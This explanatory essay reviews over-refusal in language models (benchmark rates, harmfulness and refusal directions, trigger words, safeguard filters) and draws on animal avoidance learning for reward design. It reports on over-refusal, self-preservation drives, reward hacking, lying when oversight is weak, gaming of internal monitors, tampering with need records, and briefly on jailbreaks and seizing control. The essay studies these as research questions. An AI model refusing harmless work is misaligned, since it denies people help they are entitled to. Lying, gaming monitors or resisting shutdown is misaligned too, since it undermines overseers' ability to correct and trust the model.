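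These are a developer's tests of its own models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable in November. Outside tests can give much higher rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), from April, gave 72 models instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average, the models refused 11.9 per cent of the harmless instructions, although 44 refused fewer than 10 per cent.

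Across all 72 models, over-refusal did not correlate with obeying harmful instructions. Some of the safest models, including Claude and GPT-5, refused harmless instructions no more often than much less safe models did. But among related models that were already fairly safe, the more conservative versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. So developers can improve on both measures by building a better model, but making a given model more cautious usually increases over-refusal.

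### The missing comparison

To find out whether separate scores cause over-refusal, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same labels, one with a single combined score and the other with separate scores. They would then compare how many harmless requests each refused at the same level of safety. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Dai and colleagues came close with their fixed weights, but they compared helpfulness and harmlessness without counting needless refusals.

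*HIPO* (2026) comes closest to testing separate scores for help and harm. It uses constrained reinforcement learning to train a model to follow its system prompt. In one test, the prompt required the model to refuse harmful requests but allowed harmless educational answers. The model refused 8.6 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 28.1 per cent for a model trained to imitate example answers. So a model trained under a constraint can still have a fairly low rate of over-refusal. But the two models' training methods differed in more than the split score, so the result doesn't show how much the split contributed.

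### Harm and refusal inside the model

A refusal rate can't show whether a model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one or recognised it as harmless and refused anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the first fault requires better safety data, while the second requires a better link between the model's estimate of harm and its decision to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined how several chat models represent harmfulness and refusal. As a model reads a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position. At the last position of the user's request, the hidden states for harmless requests that the model went on to refuse resembled those for other harmless requests. A few positions later, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, they resembled those for requests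 that the model refuses. In many of these cases, the model seems to have correctly classified the request as harmless before refusing it.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the hidden states directly. They calculated a "harmfulness direction", which runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, and a similar direction for refusal. Pushing a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse it. They then asked the models whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

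The second half of that result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a way of refusing. One author explained in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction mostly produces refusing words. The push could therefore have kept the answer at "No" even if it had also changed the model's judgement. The evidence from the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem.

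Later work supports a partial separation. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions differ most in the late stages of processing in one Llama model, and reports a similar structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depends on the model's perception of harm, but on little of the wider moral knowledge the model uses to judge right and wrong.

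This resembles the grid-crossing experiment in which rats with a silenced prelimbic cortex still remembered the danger but didn't slow down for it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) seem to work similarly, weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Over-refusal can be the reverse, where the model refuses without a matching prediction of harm. However, Zhao and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show that training with separate scores caused the harmfulness and refusal signals to separate.

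### Words that set off refusals

*XSTest* attributes much over-refusal to models reacting to words such as "kill" regardless of what the request means. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) investigated this by deleting the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts. Harmless requests that a model refused had hidden states closer to those of the remaining text than harmless requests it accepted did. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding, since the remaining phrases are harmless but the model has learned to associate them with refusing.

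Unbalanced training data would teach a model to rely on such cues. If 95 of the 100 training prompts containing "kill" are harmful, a model that refuses all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. If only 5 in 100 such requests from the public are harmful, refusing them all is wrong 95 per cent of the time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject more toxic prompts can also make it reject harmless prompts that superficially resemble them. This can happen without any cost model.

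*Refuse without Refusal* compared models trained only on reasons for refusing with models trained on answers that also stated the refusal. It found that training on the statement of refusal contributed to needless refusals.

Evidence of a legitimate purpose can even make models refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports this effect in small models when the prompt invoked legal authority, and describes a similar effect of explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. If these models were weighing the likely harm, such evidence should have made them refuse less.

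### Filters and deliberate caution

Safeguards outside the language model can also cause refusals. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

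The effect on specialists was much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Without the safeguards, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test, so the filters probably caused most of these refusals.

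Developers sometimes choose this caution knowingly. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

If a developer believes that helping one attacker is 100 times as bad as blocking one harmless request, they should block any request with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being an attack. About 99 of every 100 requests blocked near that threshold are harmless. This policy produces a lot of over-refusal, but the avoidance is excessive only if the developer has misjudged the harm or the odds.

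### How close the resemblance is

A language model that refuses a request because of its wording behaves much like Miyagami and colleagues' mice, which began turning back on a floor that had never hurt them. But the floor led to the electrified grid, whereas a question about killing a software process only resembles dangerous requests. The learning also differs, because a model that copies refusals from examples needs no experience of harm and no prediction error about it.

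A faulty cost model would be a closer match. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds misjudged the safety of about 14 per cent of test answers. If such a model scores harmless answers about killing computer processes as harmful, training will teach the language model to refuse, just as an inflated cost estimate kept McCarthy and colleagues' agent off the long route. A single reward model can make the same mistake, though, if the people who compared the answers preferred refusals.

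Missing information may also contribute to over-refusal. During reinforcement learning, a model gets scores only for the answers it writes. If it always refuses a certain kind of harmless request, it never earns the reward for answering, which is another case of the hot stove effect. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) provides some support for this. It rewarded a small model both for exploring potentially harmful lines of reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. These opposing rewards reduced over-refusal on ambiguous prompts without any loss of safety. But the training may have worked by teaching the model to reason better about ambiguous requests, rather than by supplying experience it had missed.

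The forced trials from the earlier checklist could distinguish between these explanations. During training, researchers could make the model answer harmless requests that it normally refuses, and score its answers as usual. If the model refused only because it had never tried answering, it should keep answering after the forcing stops. If the cost model wrongly scores those answers as harmful, the refusals should return.

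## Differences between brains and AI agents that limit the comparison

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that studying the brain could make AI safer. Humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and they can explore the world safely and cooperate. But people also wage wars and favour their own groups, so Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected properties of the brain. One property they consider is the brain's reward function, which determines what counts as good or bad for the animal. They would leave out any parts that lead to aggression or power-seeking.

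The main example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make paperclips, turns everything into them, including people. An agent that cared about others as people do would avoid causing so much suffering. One that explored cautiously would avoid huge changes it couldn't reverse, and one with drives like hunger would find each extra paperclip less rewarding.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, rather than into separate systems for reward and punishment. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and much of the striatum, and learns nearly everything from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies rewards, punishments and reflexes. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes compares the reward function to a slot in an AI's source code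 that programmers can fill with whatever they want.

In the conclusion to that series, he treats how the brain learns from reward and what it finds rewarding as separate questions. His impression is that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how it learns and practically none directly on its reward function. To study learning, an experimenter needs only something rats like, such as cheese, and something they dislike, such as shocks. Most experiments on separate reward and punishment systems work this way. They can help an engineer decide how to arrange an agent's critics, but give little guidance on what the critics should treat as harm.

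### Whom the signal protects

Pain and fear protect the animal that feels them, whereas designers usually want a punishment signal to protect somebody else. A care robot with a pain system copied from animals would learn to avoid straining its own joints. If a patient slipped while the robot was lifting them, holding on might overload its arm. The pain system would then favour letting go, so strengthening it would make the robot more dangerous.

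An agent that protected itself might also resist being switched off. *Artificial Id* (2026) nevertheless proposes giving agents internal drives and keeping them within conditions that help them persist. *Against Coercion* (2026) warns that because safety instructions leave out the model's own preservation, a model that had come to value it might treat those instructions as constraints imposed from outside. But this risk is also a reason not to build in a drive for self-preservation.

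Machines do need some protection from damage. Mahajan trained a simulated robot arm to predict its joint angles and forces during two pick-and-place movements, and treated unusually large prediction errors as a sign of damage. The system detected 82 to 83 per cent of 980 simulated faults with false alarms limited to between 1 and 5 per cent, and identified the faulty joint 79.5 per cent of the time. A simpler method that compared each reading with its usual range detected 74 to 82 per cent of faults but identified the right joint only 41 per cent of the time. After a serious fault, such a robot could stop and signal for help, which would protect it without making its survival a goal.

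Concern for oneself might also spread to others. Beren Millidge, another researcher who works on brains and AI, argues that this happens by default. The brain can't experience every situation, so it has to predict reward from its internal model of the world. If the model represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in similar ways, some of the negative value the brain assigns to one should transfer to the other.

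Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon remove this spillover. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the first bite corrects that expectation. Suppose a harm critic predicts 5 units of pain when somebody else gets hurt, and each time moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the actual outcome. The agent feels no pain, so after 20 events the prediction has fallen to about 0.6. One reader suggested that the spillover might last in very social animals, whose own welfare depends on that of others. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits once their circumstances change. Relying on the spillover would be risky because ordinary training tends to erase it.

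Byrnes thinks people care about others because the steering subsystem specifically rewards it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes a "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they're suffering. An "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to imagine that people we admire think well of us, and leads us to take pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering out of an AI.

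Byrnes doesn't think copying these two rewards would be enough. An AI driven by sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might also care about teddy bears, or fail to care about people. Approval may keep people honest partly because they could get caught, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not worry about that. Byrnes argues both sides of this last point without settling it.

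*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets a less demanding standard, under which an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours if they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually faces. By that standard, designers can keep the separate estimate of harm and train it on harm to people. They can penalise damage to the machine separately, with a much lower weight.

### Where the costs come from

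An animal's nerves respond to tissue damage, and evolution has had a long time to weed out signals that were badly wrong, so the animal doesn't have to define harm. For an AI, people have to specify the penalties or label examples of harm, and they make mistakes.

Agents can exploit those mistakes. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a lie earns a reward of 1, getting caught brings a penalty of 10, and overseers catch 5 per cent of lies. The cost critic learns that a lie brings an average penalty of 0.5, so the agent gains by lying. If the designer raises the penalty to 30, the average rises to 1.5 and the agent no longer gains. But if the agent then finds a kind of lie that overseers catch only 1 per cent of the time, the average penalty for that kind is 0.3, and the agent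 gains by lying again. The critic's estimates are accurate throughout, so a better critic wouldn't help.

Byrnes thinks that brains partly avoid this problem because thoughts, not just events, can trigger rewards and punishments. Someone who shuts their eyes after seeing a big spider doesn't feel safe. In his account, some parts of the brain learn to predict the brain's innate reactions, and these parts respond to the belief that a spider is nearby much as they would to the sight of one.

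An engineer could similarly penalise what an agent represents internally, perhaps using a signal like the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. This might punish a lie that no overseer had noticed. However, training against the signal could also teach the agent to represent its plans in ways the signal does not detect.

Animals can game their own reward signals too, as people do with addictive drugs. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied artificial agents with three hunger-like needs in two small grid tasks. The agents could exploit the reward, for example by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. They could also tamper with the record of the need. This weakens the hope that hunger-like drives would restrain the paperclip maker, because diminishing rewards offer little protection if the agent can easily make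 itself hungry again.

Engineers can't simply read better signals out of the brain, either. Researchers often train artificial networks on different goals and check which one best matches brain activity. Mineault and colleagues found that scores for matching the visual system had stayed flat for six years. They also describe a study of people who spoke only English and listened to podcasts, in which a network trained to predict the next word matched brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. If such different goals fit equally well, researchers can't tell from the match which one the brain has.

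Designers can still take a more modest lesson from the body, which is to use several signs of the same danger. An animal may hear a predator, see it or feel its bite. A designer can likewise measure a harm in several independent ways, so that an agent has to falsify every measurement to avoid the penalty.

### Reactions that need no learning

Animals can freeze or withdraw by reflex before they have learned anything about a danger, but a cost critic only makes predictions. An agent with only a cost critic would therefore avoid some faults of the aversive system, such as the reflex that kept the simulated agent in a painful place. But it would also have no protection until it had learned what to avoid.

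In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the NeuroAI roadmap, describes the superior colliculus as one source of early protection. This mostly innate visual area quickly detects movement, faces and threats, so the animal can react before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Designers can build in fast reactions such as emergency braking. They can also train an agent on demonstrations first, so it doesn't have to discover every danger by itself. Another option is to start it with high penalty estimates for anything unfamiliar. Mahajan compares these estimates to animals' fear of new things, but thinks one fixed starting value can't explain why mice approach a new object, retreat and then approach again. Mahajan suggests that the brain keeps both fearful and neutral values and shifts between them as its belief about the threat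 changes.

Suppose a mouse's curiosity about an object is worth 2, and its fearful and neutral values for the object are −5 and 0. If the mouse thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a threat, approaching is worth 2 − (0.6 × 5) = −1, so it stays away. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, approaching is worth 2 − (0.2 × 5) = 1, so it goes closer. An agent built this way could explore without permanently losing its caution.

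Built-in reactions are most useful when the first mistake could be disastrous or there is no time to plan. Their influence should usually decrease as the agent's predictions improve, as fear's did in Mahajan's flexible agent. Otherwise, they could reintroduce the excessive avoidance that a plain cost critic would not cause.

### Weighing harm and limiting it

A starving rat will accept more pain for food than a well-fed one. As Mineault and colleagues note, many basic rewards depend on the state of the body, so water is worth a lot to a thirsty person and very little after a long drink. In constrained training, the limit on harm stays the same however much reward is at stake. Designers therefore can't use experiments on how animals trade food against pain to decide where to set that limit.

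It is also less obvious what excessive avoidance means for an agent that isn't free to make such trades. The Lagrange multiplier gives a way to compare reward and harm. In the earlier example, the multiplier settled at 2, so raising the harm limit by one unit would let the agent get 2 more units of reward. If the designer thinks a unit of harm is only as bad as losing 1 unit of reward, the limit is too strict and the agent avoids too much, but if the designer thinks it is as bad as losing 5, the limit is too loose.

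Mahajan thinks the brain more closely resembles constrained training, with fear acting as a soft constraint on a system that seeks reward. But a large enough reward can override a soft constraint, so the constraint works more like a penalty than a limit.

For harm to others, a fixed limit may be better than copying the brain's trade-offs. A hungry rat that accepts more shocks bears the pain itself, but an agent that did more harm whenever its task became more valuable would impose that harm on people who might gain nothing. Mineault and colleagues propose testing agents in approach-avoidance conflicts and checking whether they make trade-offs the way animals and people do. This works well for testing a brain model, but on its own it is a poor test of safety because an agent could pass by copying our excessive avoidance or our recklessness.

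An agent under such limits may also find a harmful plan that the cost signal doesn't cover. Byrnes sketches an agent that scores each plan on how well it fits the idea of making lots of paperclips and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then picks a plan that does well on both. The control score has to cover the whole plan, because an agent judged only on the final result could seize control now and hand it back later. Cost critics can also count harm along the way, but someone still has to define "control" well enough to measure it.

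A designer could combine the two approaches by setting firm limits on serious harm to people and letting the agent weigh minor drawbacks, such as energy use, against reward.

### When learning stops

Many deployed language models have fixed weights, so they don't learn lasting lessons from their conversations. Someone who avoids parties may go to one, enjoy it and go again, but if a user persuades one of these models to answer a harmless question it first refused, the model will be just as likely to refuse the next user. Explanations such as the hot stove effect therefore apply to the model's training, not to what happens after its release. For the same reason, one bad experience after release can't make the model permanently more fearful.

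Developers can still learn from those conversations and train a new version, so a kind of exposure therapy can happen between releases. Models can also adapt within a conversation, and *Artificial Id* envisages a controlled way for agents to keep adapting after deployment.

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn continually, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he argues that aligning such agents is much harder than aligning today's language models. In July 2026 he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. If he is right, a language model may have learned much of its caution by copying text, and theories of prediction error will explain only part of that caution. A reader objected that brain-like AI and language models raise much the same alignment questions, because developers also train language models on rewards, which another model produces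 by interpreting written rules.

An agent that keeps learning shouldn't necessarily try everything it avoids. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be rewarding and could change what they want, so unlike the cat that avoids every stove, they are right not to find out what it is like.

According to Byrnes, an AI agent whose values keep updating may learn to exploit errors in its reward function, but if the designer stops the updating, the agent's values will depend heavily on what it happened to experience first. Unlike therapists, engineers can make a copy of the agent try something in simulation, study how its values change and then discard the copy. Forced trials are safest when run on such a copy, before the results affect the agent that people use.

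### Reasons to have separate channels

The firing-rate argument for separate channels applies to neurons but not to software. An engineer can also ignore the dispute over what serotonin signals and decide whether separate channels are useful for other reasons.

Mahajan describes separate values as "control knobs" that designers can adjust individually. He cites 2023 work on language models by Go and colleagues, in which scores built from several components generalised better than a single overall score and did more to prevent reward hacking. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with a separate learner for each bodily need, where the learners compete to choose the next action. This arrangement helped the agents explore and adapt to a changing world.

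These are reasons to have several channels, but not specifically two. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the brain's learning centre. Byrnes thinks the human brain may have hundreds or thousands of separate predictors, including ones for goosebumps, crying and fleeing. A designer should therefore use separate channels for penalties that people would want to treat differently. The care robot needs one critic for injuries to patients and another for wear on its motors, because a hospital would set very different limits on the two.
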